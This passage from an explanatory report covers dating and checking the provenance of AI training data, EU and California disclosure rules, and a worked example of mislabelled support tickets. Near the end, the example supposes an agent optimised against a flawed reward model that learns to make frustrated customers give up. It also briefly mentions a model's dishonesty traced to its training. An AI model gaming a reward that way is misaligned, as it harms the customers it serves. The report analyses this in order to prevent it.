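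The researchers corrected the errors before reporting any results, using the Federal Reserve's index of documents and release dates. They also used it to find 24 sets of minutes that were missing because someone had stored them under unusual file names, and eight statements dated a day too early. The wording of the minutes would not have revealed most of these problems. They were easy to find because the Federal Reserve still exists and keeps a good index. The buyer of a closed company's archive may not have one.

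The same study shows how to estimate when a corpus ends by searching its text, using OLMo-2, an open model with a documented cutoff of December 2023. Arunkumar and colleagues searched an index of its main pretraining text for 14-word phrases that each first appeared in a specific Federal Reserve document. They found phrases from 68 per cent of the documents released up to 2021, but none from documents released in 2023 or later. The last match was from a statement released on 2 November 2022. At least for this kind of text, the corpus seems to stop a year earlier than its documentation suggests. Some phrases could have come from news reports quoting the documents, but that would only make later matches more likely.

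If the training text is secret, researchers can only test the model, which works much less well. One common method assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. When Arunkumar and colleagues compared documents of the same type and year, this method barely separated those in OLMo-2's corpus from those that weren't. Its AUROC was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5.

Testing a model on later events can also mislead. The researchers gave models the name of a quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2 per cent. A model whose training text ended in 2011 had an AUROC of 0.60 for quarters from 2012 to 2024, though its training text couldn't have included those results. Perhaps it associates some dates with growth more than others. A score above 0.5, the level expected by chance, therefore doesn't prove that a model was trained on the answers. Most of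 the modern models did better than models with no access to the answers, so they had probably learned something about the results in training.

### Finding a break in a series of numbers

Old numerical records can't be dated by their vocabulary, but a change in how people made them often leaves a jump in the values. Climatologists have looked for such jumps for decades, because a weather station that moves from a city roof to an airfield may suddenly seem to record a cooler climate. They often use the *standard normal homogeneity test*, which Hans Alexandersson published in 1986 for rainfall records.

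The test starts by putting the values on a common scale. For each value *x*, subtract the average of the whole series and divide by its standard deviation *s*:

*z* = (*x* − *x̄*) / *s*

Then split the series of *n* values after the first *k* and calculate

*T*(*k*) = *k*·*z̄*₁² + (*n* − *k*)·*z̄*₂²

Here *z̄*₁ is the average of the standardised values before the split and *z̄*₂ is the average after it. If nothing has changed, both should be near zero and *T*(*k*) will be small. If the level has jumped, one average will be well below zero and the other well above, but both add to *T*(*k*) because they are squared. The analyst tries every possible split and takes the largest *T*(*k*).

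Suppose a developer has ten months of an old forum's moderation log and calculates what percentage of reviewed posts moderators removed each month. The average is 24%, and the sample standard deviation is 6 percentage points.

| Month | Posts removed (%) | *z* | *T*(*k*) for a split after this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 16 | −1.33 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 23 | −0.17 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 18 | −1.00 | 3.75 |
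| 5 | 25 | 0.17 | 3.21 |
| 6 | 17 | −1.17 | **6.67** |
| 7 | 27 | 0.50 | 5.83 |
| 8 | 31 | 1.17 | 3.40 |
| 9 | 33 | 1.50 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 29 | 0.83 | |

The largest value comes from a split after month 6. The first six standardised values average −0.667 and the last four average 1, so *T*(6) = 6 × 0.444 + 4 × 1 = 6.67.

The developer compares this with a critical value, which a series with no break would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. For ten values, the critical value is about 5.7, according to a table that Alexandersson and Anders Moberg published in 1997. The log's score is higher, which is reasonable evidence of a break around month 6. The split after month 7 scores nearly as high, so a search for the cause should cover the neighbouring months too.

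The critical value assumes that the data vary independently around a steady level. Moderation data often don't, because a quarrel that starts in one month can carry on into the next. A gradual trend can also produce a high score. Even if every assumption holds, a developer who tests 200 unrelated series should expect about ten false alarms.

The test can also miss a change if the analyst chooses the wrong series. In the earlier example of a company whose new manager told staff to put billing first, the total number of urgent tickets stayed the same. A test of monthly totals would probably find nothing, but separate tests for login and billing tickets should each find a break.

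### Two breaks in sea temperatures

A jump in a station's temperature record may reflect a real change in temperature, so climatologists usually compare the station with its neighbours and test the difference between their readings for a jump. If the whole region got colder, the difference stays about the same. If only one station's readings dropped, someone probably moved the station or changed its instruments.

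David Thompson, John Kennedy and colleagues used a similar comparison in a 2008 paper in *Nature*. They removed the estimated effects of El Niño and some other natural variation from the global temperature record, which exposed a sudden drop of about 0.3 °C in late 1945. Unlike other sharp drops in the record, this one didn't follow a volcanic eruption. It also appeared in sea temperatures but not on land, which is hard to explain if the planet really cooled.

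Researchers could find the cause of the 1945 drop in recorded sea temperatures because the records still showed which country each ship came from. For most of the time the United States was in the Second World War, about 80 per cent of the measurements came from US ships and 5 per cent from British ones. In the years just after the war, about 30 per cent were American and half were British. American crews mostly measured water at the engine-room intake, where it tended to be slightly too warm, while British crews mostly hauled it up in uninsulated buckets, where it cooled before anyone read the thermometer. The drop came largely from this change in ships. Without the country of each ship, researchers would still have known that something was wrong in 1945, but it would have been much harder to explain or correct.

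In 2019, Duo Chan and Peter Huybers found a different kind of fault by comparing water temperatures that ships from different countries had measured close together in place and time, which should have been nearly the same. One large batch of Japanese records was consistently too cold because someone had dropped the digit after the decimal point when digitising them, so 18.9 °C became 18 °C. If all ten final digits are equally common, this lowers the average by 0.45 °C, which is a large error in a study of climate change.

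The missing decimals alone wouldn't have proved this, because rounding to the nearest degree would also have left only whole numbers. But rounding would hardly have changed the average, so the comparison with other ships shows which of the two happened. A developer who inherits old quality scores that are all whole numbers has the same problem, and may be able to solve it if a few of the original scores survive elsewhere.

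### What a break can't explain

The forum's removal rate could have jumped because managers issued a stricter rule book, because spammers arrived, or because the export left out some of the posts that moderators had approved. *T*(6) would be 6.67 in every case, but the right response depends on the cause. If the export was faulty, the developer should repair the later months or discard them. If the rules changed, the developer may want to treat the two periods as following different standards. If spam increased, the developer should leave the log as it is, because correcting the jump would remove a real event from the record.

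A second forum on the same subject could help explain the rise in removals. If its removal rate rose in the same month, spam is a likely explanation. If it didn't, the cause was probably inside the first forum, but it could still be a change in the rules, a problem with the export or a local quarrel. To find out which, the developer needs a document or a former moderator.

Data can also pass these tests without being authentic or reliable. A fault that affects every record equally creates no break. The German Credit codes, for example, had the wrong meanings for all 1,000 borrowers, so nothing changed partway through the file. And someone who invents a series can make it steady.

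The same is true of text. Underwood and colleagues trained a second model to tell genuine historical passages from AI imitations, and it was right 88 per cent of the time on passages it hadn't seen. Most language models scored below 35 out of 100 for how well their writing passed as human, but a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned scored 88.4. They advise against giving this score much weight, because fine-tuning seems to raise it fairly easily.

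## What must AI developers disclose about where training data came from?

In the European Union and California, developers must publish a general summary of the data behind many of their AI models. They don't have to explain how the records were made or what instructions labellers followed. The EU has stricter rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, but developers can keep most of the resulting documentation private.

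### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, a developer's data practices must cover how the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also cover labelling, cleaning, and the developer's assumptions about what the data measures.

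Suppose a developer buys the records of a recruitment firm that has closed and trains a screening system on the firm's decisions to reject applicants. The records are about people, so the developer has to consider why the firm kept them. The duty to examine assumptions may matter even more, because if staff rejected everyone who applied after a job was filled, a rejection is poor evidence that the applicant was unsuitable.

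The developer may not have to disclose the data's original purpose at all if it first removes enough personal details that the data no longer counts as personal. But that purpose would still affect what the model learns just as much.

Article 10 has no specific rule for data of unknown origin. Developers must identify gaps that prevent them from complying and how to address them. An unknown origin could be such a gap, but it's unclear whether a developer could simply record the origin as unknown or would have to find other data.

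These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The EU's public summary

A separate duty covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone who has put a new one on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to do so. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

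Developers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, including alignment, but the detail required depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one and a link to it. "Large" means more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type, such as text or images.
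- **Web pages the developer collected:** the first and last month of collection, and the domains that supplied the most content (the top 10 per cent, or fewer for small companies).
- **Data licensed from rights holders:** only whether the developer has such licences, and for what type of data.
- **Other private datasets:** the names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description of their contents.
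- **Users' data:** whether the developer trained on it, and which products it came from.
- **AI-generated data:** the names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market.
- **Everything else:** a description in the developer's own words.

A developer that licenses a closed company's archive from its owner may therefore have to disclose only that it has licensed some text. An outright purchase seems to fall under "other private datasets". Google's purchase of the Spirit Airlines archive is public knowledge, so Google might have to name it if the archive becomes one of a model's main private datasets, but it wouldn't have to name an archive it bought quietly through a broker.

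Old books that a developer scans itself and preference labels that it commissions both go under "everything else", the part of the form with the fewest set questions. That part includes some of the data most likely to affect a model's behavior.

The form also has a field for the latest date on which the developer obtained any data. Emails from the 1990s that a developer bought in 2026 would count as 2026 data, so the field reveals little about the records' age.

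### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, with exemptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must cover twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, the types of labels, the period of collection, and the dates when the developer first used the data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning and testing.

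The law may also apply to small firms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies that materially modify someone else's model to check whether the law covers them. Such companies could include a startup that fine-tunes an open model on an old archive and offers the result to the public.

Developers have to describe only the cleaning they did themselves. If a company deleted customer complaints from its archive before selling it, the developer that bought it doesn't have to mention the deletion. The collection period is ambiguous for old records. If a developer buys a company's emails from 2018 to 2025 and the sale takes place in 2026, the collection period could mean the years in which the company accumulated the emails or the date of the purchase.

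AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) says the state would probably enforce the act through its unfair competition law.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn California's training data disclosure law. It argues that the law compels speech, is too vague, and would take xAI's property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but he did not find that it was likely to. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so the disclosure duty remains in force.

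### When the origin or date is unknown

The table shows what a developer has to write about data whose history it doesn't know.

| Rule | Origin unknown | Collection period unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | No specific rule; identify gaps that prevent compliance and how to address them | The same |
| EU template: public datasets | A link or general description is enough | "Not known" |
| EU template: private datasets not publicly known | Describe the contents only | Nothing, because dates are optional |
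| EU template: the developer's own crawling | List the main domains | No "not known" option |
| EU template: scans, human labels and other sources | Describe the sources, with no rule for unknown ones | Nothing, because the form has no field for dates |
| AB 2013 | No provision | No provision |

Only the EU template expressly allows for missing history. It lets developers answer "not known" for public datasets. It also allows gaps for models that were on the market before August 2025, if the developer can't find some of the information despite its best efforts or if finding it would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must state the gap and justify it.

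That second rule depends on the age of the model, but it would make more sense to base it on the age of the data. A developer who trains a new model on a 30-year-old archive can't rely on the rule, even though they may have a much better excuse than one who kept poor notes in 2024.

California law lets developers give ranges and estimates for the number of data points but has no similar allowance for dates or sources. If the period is unknown, the safest course is probably to say so and give whatever limits the developer can establish, such as "no later than 2015".

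### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra went on sale in the EU in September 2026. The table compares some of the template's fields with OpenAI's answers in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Field | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, with no link or dates |
| Licences from rights holders: yes or no | "Other", a box that isn't in the template, with a note about "broad partnerships" |
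| Contents of private datasets | "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Period of crawling | "Approximately March 2013 – May 2026" |
| Main domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" |
| Models that generated data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
| Other sources | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors, including examples of office work by experienced professionals |

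A reader would expect the last row to include preference labels, but OpenAI doesn't mention them. It also doesn't describe the people who made the data or the instructions they followed. The row on AI models is better because it lists three of the sources, which would help a developer worried that models pass on traits through the text they generate.

The crawling dates are puzzling because they begin in 2013, and OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Perhaps someone else collected the earliest pages, or 2013 is when the pages first appeared. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives approximately 2018 as the year the company began collecting data. Both statements can be true if "collection" means different things in each, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

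OpenAI's California summary covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. It gives 2021 as the year OpenAI first used its datasets, although the company had trained GPT-2 on WebText by 2019. The date is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't define it. OpenAI may have meant only the datasets behind systems that the law covers.

### Anthropic, Google and the open developers

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the EU summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which uses 242 measures of how transparent a summary is and how useful it would be to people who want to exercise their rights. The grades below come from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

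| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |

The number of summaries has grown quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five in January 2026, and the lab had found 80 by December. The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none that it could find, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Some of those summaries may exist, since there is no central register, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

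The grades are a rough guide to how well a developer filled in the form. The form doesn't require labelling instructions, so a summary could presumably get the top grade without including any.

Some of the fields are coarse. In the size field, Google puts the training text for Gemini 3 Pro in the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, and Hugging Face puts SmolLM3, a far smaller model, in the same band.

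Neither law requires Anthropic's most useful disclosures about alignment-relevant data. In an earlier notice about Claude's training, Anthropic said it used a "constitution", a set of written principles based partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it linked the previous version's dishonesty to specific parts of that version's training. This shows more about how data affected the model's behavior than anything in OpenAI's EU form. Anthropic's California disclosure, however, was as general as OpenAI's, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

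Disclosure was easier for the open developers. Maynard found that the developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 reported no user data, no commercial licences and no crawling of their own, so they had no business partners to protect. Their public sources may still be poorly documented.

The main advantage of an open corpus is that outsiders can check the developer's description of it. Researchers came to doubt OLMo-2's documented cutoff date by searching its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search on GPT-6 Astra's data.

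### Why developers say so little

Developers' main public argument is that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its lawsuit, xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that finding good data is expensive, and that even a partial list of sources would show rivals what to collect. The European Commission partly accepts this reasoning, which is why its form requires so little detail about private data.

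California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supported by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the law to an ingredient label and notes that developers don't have to hand over the datasets. The comparison makes the law sound stricter than it is, since food makers list ingredients in order of weight and AI developers don't have to give proportions.

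OpenAI's California summary suggests that a developer can respond to the law without helping a rival much. That weakens xAI's argument about trade secrets, if the state accepts such summaries. But xAI has a point about vagueness, because the law doesn't define how much detail is enough. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

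Copyright gives developers another reason not to name their sources, because doing so helps the owners sue. In December 2025, OpenAI told California lawmakers that developers shouldn't have to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, and pointed instead to its agreements with news organisations (Wu, 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*). Critics respond that companies have a conflict of interest. A fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports California in the case, argues that the companies building these systems shouldn't also decide what the public learns about those systems.

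Privacy is a reason both for and against disclosure. Naming a closed company's archive could expose former staff if some personal details were left in, but those staff may also want to know that a developer has their messages. Asking developers directly doesn't seem to work well. Researchers at two Californian universities sent requests for personal data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the responses addressed the request for training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

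Security is a reasonable argument for not disclosing which live websites a developer uses, because someone who knew could plant harmful text on them before the next crawl. The argument is weak for old records, because outsiders can't add anything to an archive the developer already holds.

None of these reasons justifies hiding how much is unknown. A developer could keep its suppliers' names private and still disclose what share of its purchased records came without dates or labelling instructions.

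### What outsiders can learn about internal records

A vague summary is weak evidence that a developer keeps poor records. OpenAI's public answer would be the same whether it holds a full custody history for every private dataset it used or just invoices and little else.

Regulators can see more than the public. Annex XI of the AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of where their data came from and how they obtained, selected and cleaned it. The AI Office can request this documentation. It can also check whether a developer filled in the public summary form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the Office is already investigating compliance with the summary rules.

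Companies also exchange information that they don't publish. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large businesses that includes IBM, released *Data Provenance Standards* in 2024 for datasets that pass from one organisation to another. The standards have fields for the data's original source, the method that produced it and the range of dates when it was produced, as well as consent, licence and intended use. The EU template doesn't require the source, method or dates for an unnamed private dataset. So companies that deal in data evidently consider its dates and methods worth recording, even though they needn't tell the public. But the standards are voluntary, and a supplier can't fill in dates it doesn't know.

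Outsiders have learned the most about internal records through the courts, as with the Spirit inventory. In a copyright case against Meta, the company disclosed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training data. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If the judge is right, Meta either withheld part of the list or lacks the records to produce a complete one.

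## What should be written down when the collection conditions are unknown?

Developers who can't find out how old records were made should still write down what they know about the records, how they know it, and where they have looked for the missing information. Dataset forms rarely have room for the last two.

No standard covers what to record about alignment-relevant data when the collection conditions are unknown, so the minimum record below combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has tested the combination. Most of its fields address faults that have already misled people, such as the wrong code table in the German Credit data. Its method for grading evidence draws on the practices of archivists, museums, biologists and hospitals, who all have to describe things with incomplete histories.

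UNIDROIT (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that drafts model laws, is preparing guidelines on cultural objects with gaps in their history. Its working group considered calling them "orphan", "unprovenanced", "undocumented" or "insufficiently provenanced" objects, but hadn't agreed on a term after four sessions. These terms don't all mean the same thing, because a painting can have many documents and still lack the one that covers 1938. An archive can also be well documented in some ways and not in others, so it makes more sense to grade each statement about it than to label the whole archive.

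### Grading each statement

Five grades are enough for most purposes.

| Grade | When to use it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A document from the time supports the statement | Which document |
| Inferred | Someone worked it out from the data or other evidence | The method and the likely error |
| Asserted | The seller or holder said so, and nobody has checked | Who said it, and when |
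| Sought and not found | Someone looked for the answer without success | Where they looked, and when |
| Not sought | Nobody has looked | Nothing |

The closest existing scheme belongs to the Gene Ontology, a shared database of what genes do. Every statement in it carries a code for the evidence behind it. The *Guide to GO evidence codes* includes categories for experiments, computer analysis, statements by a paper's authors, curators' judgement, and automatic entries that no person has reviewed.

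The GO Wiki's *No biological Data available (ND) evidence code* describes another code, which means that a curator looked for information and had found none by a given date. The code applies to only one aspect of a gene, such as where in the cell its product works. Some groups of curators search only published papers, while others also compare gene sequences, and a separate reference shows when a curator has done both. A developer should be just as specific about where they looked, so that someone who reads "searched the company wiki" knows to try the email next.

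HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a code list for exchanging health data, records why a value is missing from a patient's record. It has separate codes for a source who was asked and didn't know, one who was asked and refused to answer, and one who was never asked. Another code is for a source system that couldn't hold the information. These reasons are also useful in a "sought and not found" entry. A founder who refuses to discuss deleted messages is more worrying than one who has forgotten, and if the old ticket software had no field for why a ticket was closed, there is no point in searching for those values.

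Records should avoid using one entry for several kinds of missing information, as SPDX does. SPDX is a format software developers use to list the parts of a program and their licences. In a beta version, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, the entry "no assertion" can mean that someone tried to determine the licence and failed, that nobody tried, or that someone withheld the answer on purpose. The entry is still better than a blank, from which readers can conclude nothing, but it doesn't help them decide whether to look further.

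The five grades describe how someone knows a thing, not how sure they are. For example, the German Credit code table was documented but wrong, and an inference from a million timestamps may be almost certain. The note should therefore state the level of confidence. Under the American Alliance of Museums' guidelines, which the University of Texas follows for its art records, staff mark uncertain information with "possibly" or "probably" and explain it in a footnote.

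Archivists can already store most of this in a form that software can search. *RiC-CM Version 1.0* (2023), the International Council on Archives' model for describing records, lets an archivist attach a source, a date and a level of certainty to a single link, such as the one between a file and its creator. CIDOC CRM's *CRMinf*, a model for museums, connects a statement to the people who hold it and their justification. Neither model includes the five grades, but a developer could add them as a list of permitted values.

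### The fields of the record

| Field | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Custody history | Who held the records and when, including gaps | Any holder could have changed or removed something |
| Creating system and version | The software that made the records, with dates of changes | A hospital's new software gave every measurement a new code, and models failed |
| Original purpose and incentives | Why people made the records, and what they gained or lost by what they wrote | Staff with a target may record success where there was none |
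| Selection and deletion rules | What people kept, removed or withheld, who decided and why | The remaining data doesn't show what is gone |
| Code tables | The meaning of each code in each period | Wrong meanings made 92 women in the German Credit data into men |
| Dates | Separate dates for the event, the recording, any migration and the acquisition | Catalogue dates with an unexpected meaning let later books into a corpus that should have ended in 1913 |
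| Breaks | Known or suspected changes, with a date range and possible causes | Pooling two periods can teach a pattern that was true in neither |
| Labelling instructions and tool version | The rules that people or software followed when labelling | Perspective's toxicity scores changed while the texts stayed the same |
| Model-written text | Whether an AI model wrote or edited any of it, and which one | Models may pass on traits through text that looks harmless |

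One nine-field record can cover a whole series, such as all the tickets from one help desk, with a new entry wherever an answer changes.

Much of this is routine for archivists. Under *ISAD(G)*, the general international standard for describing archives, they record each transfer of custody, any reuse of the records for another purpose and any move to new software, with dates where possible. They also note when the history is unknown. For electronic records, they describe the design of the system as well. The standard's history of the creator covers an organisation's functions and purpose, but has no specific place for what staff gained by recording one thing instead of another. Developers have more reason than archivists to care about that, because a model trained on the records may learn the staff's incentives along with their work.

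An example in *ISAD(G)* from the French justice ministry shows why deletion rules should be recorded. In 1996, archivists thinned out files about the conditional release of prisoners from 1959 to 1970. They kept every file on a prisoner with a sentence of five years or more, and a random one in twenty of the others. If a box held 100 surviving files of the first kind and 50 of the second, a historian who didn't know the rule would think that two-thirds of the cases involved long sentences. A historian who knew it could count each of the 50 as twenty, and so estimate that there were about 1,000 shorter sentences and that long ones made up only 9 per cent of the total.

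A developer can record its own deletions in detail. Kocur kept a ledger of every document that the content filters rejected from the Polish corpus, along with the filter settings at the time. If he loosens a filter, the software rechecks the documents that the stricter version rejected.

The four dates are easy to confuse. An employee might notice a fault on 2 May and open a ticket on 6 May. The company might move the ticket to new software three years later, and a developer might buy it in 2026. If the new software put its own date on every ticket it imported, a careless reader would think a huge number of complaints had arrived on one day. Dates for a group of records can be approximate. The International Council on Archives has separate relations for the date when all, most or some of a group's members were created, so a developer can write "most tickets date from 2016 to 2024" without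 claiming it of every ticket.

SDMX, a data exchange standard used by official statisticians, offers a model for recording breaks in data. Its code list (SDMX, 2025) has flags for values that follow a change of method or content, values with a slightly different definition, and estimates. The reasons for breaks are in a separate code list, which is useful because a developer can flag a jump first and add its cause later. But the default flag is "normal value", so a number that nobody has examined looks the same as one that somebody has approved, and for legacy records the default should instead be "not sought".

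### An invented archive of support tickets

A hypothetical company sold accounting software for 13 years and then closed. A developer bought its 400,000 support tickets, 100,000 of them from before March 2019, when the company changed its help-desk software. The share of tickets marked "resolved" jumped from 62 to 81 per cent that month.

Perhaps the new software helped staff solve more problems. Or perhaps it closed a ticket automatically when the customer stopped replying and marked it "resolved". If the true rate stayed at 62 per cent, 19 of every 81 "successes", or about 23 per cent, are customers who gave up. For a true rate of *r* per cent after the change, the share of false successes is

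(81 − *r*) / 81

so it would be 14 per cent if staff really did improve to 70, and zero if they improved to 81. The labels alone can't show which is right.

The developer's record might look like this after a week's work.

| Field | Entry | Grade and note |
|---|---|---|
| Custody history | The founder sold the archive to a broker in May 2026, and the broker sold it to the developer in June | Documented: both contracts |
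| Custody history | Nobody removed tickets before the sale | Asserted: founder, 9 June 2026 |
| Creating system | New help-desk software from 4 March 2019 | Documented: invoice |
| Creating system | Version of the new software | Sought and not found: invoices, wiki |
| Purpose and incentives | Support staff earned a bonus for a high share of resolved tickets | Asserted: former support manager |
| Selection and deletion | Any rule for purging old tickets | Sought and not found: wiki, settings, email |
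| Code tables | Before the change, "resolved" meant that staff had checked the fault was gone | Documented: 2014 staff manual |
| Dates | The older tickets moved to the new system on 3 March 2019 | Inferred: all have that "last modified" date; within a day |
| Breaks | The resolved rate jumped in March 2019 | Inferred: break test on monthly rates; within a month |
| Labelling instructions | The new software marked a ticket "resolved" after seven days of silence | Inferred: closing times; almost certain |
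| Model-written text | Whether staff used a chatbot to draft replies | Not sought |

The entry on labelling matters most, and it came from metadata. After the change, 57,000 tickets closed exactly 168 hours after the last staff message, with no customer reply in between. No earlier ticket had done so. If the developer sets those 57,000 aside as unresolved, the rate after March 2019 is 62 per cent again.

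Some of the silent customers may have been satisfied and not written back. The developer therefore reads a random 200 of the 57,000 tickets and finds that in 120 of them, the same customer soon reported the same fault again or cancelled the subscription. That is 60 per cent, with a margin of about 7 points either way. It is a minimum, since some customers will have given up without doing either. So the false successes are probably between 12 and 23 per cent of all the tickets marked "resolved" after the change. The developer should record that range, along with the sample size and the method.

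### What a reward model would learn

A *reward model* is a model that developers train to score another model's work. Here, it would read a ticket and a reply and predict whether the ticket ended up "resolved". The developer would then train a support agent to write replies that score well.

Suppose staff answered half of the tickets directly and, for the other half, set the customer a chore, such as reinstalling the program and sending in log files. The table shows 100 typical tickets. Staff did equally good work before and after the change, and we assume for simplicity that every silent customer has given up.

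| | Direct answer | Chore |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 50 | 50 |
| Staff fixed the fault | 36 | 26 |
| Customer gave up | 2 | 17 |
| Customer kept complaining | 12 | 7 |
| "Resolved" under the old software | 36 (72%) | 26 (52%) |
| "Resolved" under the new software | 38 (76%) | 43 (86%) |

Direct answers fixed more faults, but more customers stopped replying after being given a chore, and the new software labelled those tickets "resolved". A reward model trained on the later tickets would therefore score chores higher. Training on all 13 years wouldn't help, because three-quarters of the tickets come from after the change. Over the whole archive, 75 per cent of direct answers and 77.5 per cent of chores are labelled "resolved". In this example, chores wrongly rank above direct answers whenever more than two-thirds of the tickets are late ones, which can easily happen at a company that grew.

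An agent trained on this reward might go further than the staff did, because it can try thousands of replies and keep the ones that make customers stop responding.

A developer normally checks a reward model on tickets held back from training, but this would miss the fault because those tickets have the same false labels. A model that has learned to reward silence would do well on them. The fields on breaks and on the creating system would prompt someone to look at March 2019, and the exact closing times would let them work out the rule. The manager's story about bonuses is only an assertion, but it would explain why nobody at the company complained about the new label. The custody history would not help, because every ticket is authentic.

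### Choosing what to do with the doubtful years

The developer could drop the labels and keep the text, train one model with data from the doubtful period and one without it, tag that data so that the model can distinguish it, or exclude it. The developer could also try to repair the labels, since the closing times identify the automatic closures. The table shows how a perfectly accurate reward model would score the two kinds of reply under several of these treatments.

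| Treatment | Direct answer | Chore |
|---|---|---|
| Use every label as found | 75% | 77.5% |
| Exclude everything after the change | 72% | 52% |
| Tag each period, and ask for scores by the old standard | 72% | 52% |
| Delete only the automatically closed tickets | 74% | 70% |
| Relabel those tickets as unresolved | 72% | 52% |

Deleting the 57,000 automatically closed tickets is a poor remedy. About 51,000 of them were failed chores, so deleting them would remove most of the evidence that chores fail. The measured gap would shrink to 4 points, when the real gap is 20.

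Relabelling them is better. It mislabels replies that satisfied a customer who then said nothing, but the sample limits how large that error could be. Even if 40 per cent of the silent customers were satisfied with each kind of reply, direct answers would still have succeeded more often after the change, by 74 per cent to 66.

Excluding the later years also gives the right ranking, but it discards 300,000 tickets and everything customers asked about newer products. That is a reasonable choice if the developer can't work out the rule, or if the earlier years are enough for the job.

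Tagging keeps all the data, but it only works if the developer knows which period had the better standard. It also requires the model to apply the old standard to products it has only seen under the new one. The experiments on metadata conditioning suggest that a reward model with period tags may be unreliable if someone forgets to supply a tag.

When the cause of a break is unknown, the most informative choice is to train with and without the doubtful period. A model trained only on 100,000 early tickets has also seen less data, so the developer should compare it with one trained on 100,000 tickets drawn at random from all 13 years. If the two models rank replies the same way, the break may not matter for this use. If the rankings differ, people can judge a few hundred of the disputed replies. Bollen and colleagues made a similar comparison when they removed fiction from the Google Books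 data.

Dropping the labels avoids the risk of a flawed reward model, because none would be trained. But half of the replies in the text still set chores, and an agent trained to imitate the staff would set them just as often. The text is therefore better suited to pretraining, or to supplying the background of a simulated workplace, than to showing an agent how to treat customers.

No published experiment seems to compare all these choices on the same archive. The best evidence for repair comes from work on MIMIC-III, where grouping the hospital's old and new codes by meaning helped every model and kept the data from both systems. The evidence for exclusion is harder to interpret, because the filter that Tice and colleagues used on text about AI also removed neutral material. Whatever the developer chooses, it should test the finished agent on conversations that resemble the doubtful tickets,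 including some in which the customer is close to giving up, since bad conduct may not show up in other conversations.

### How much tracing a use deserves

Tracing takes time, and it can fail. The American Alliance of Museums' *Taking A Fresh Look At Provenance* describes how ten changes to a single record added a hundred years of history. In 2014 Kunstmuseum Bern, a Swiss museum, inherited the collection of Cornelius Gurlitt, whose father had dealt in art under the Nazis. Proveana's *The Gurlitt art trove* reports that researchers identified nine works as looted but couldn't fill the gaps in the history of many others despite intense research.

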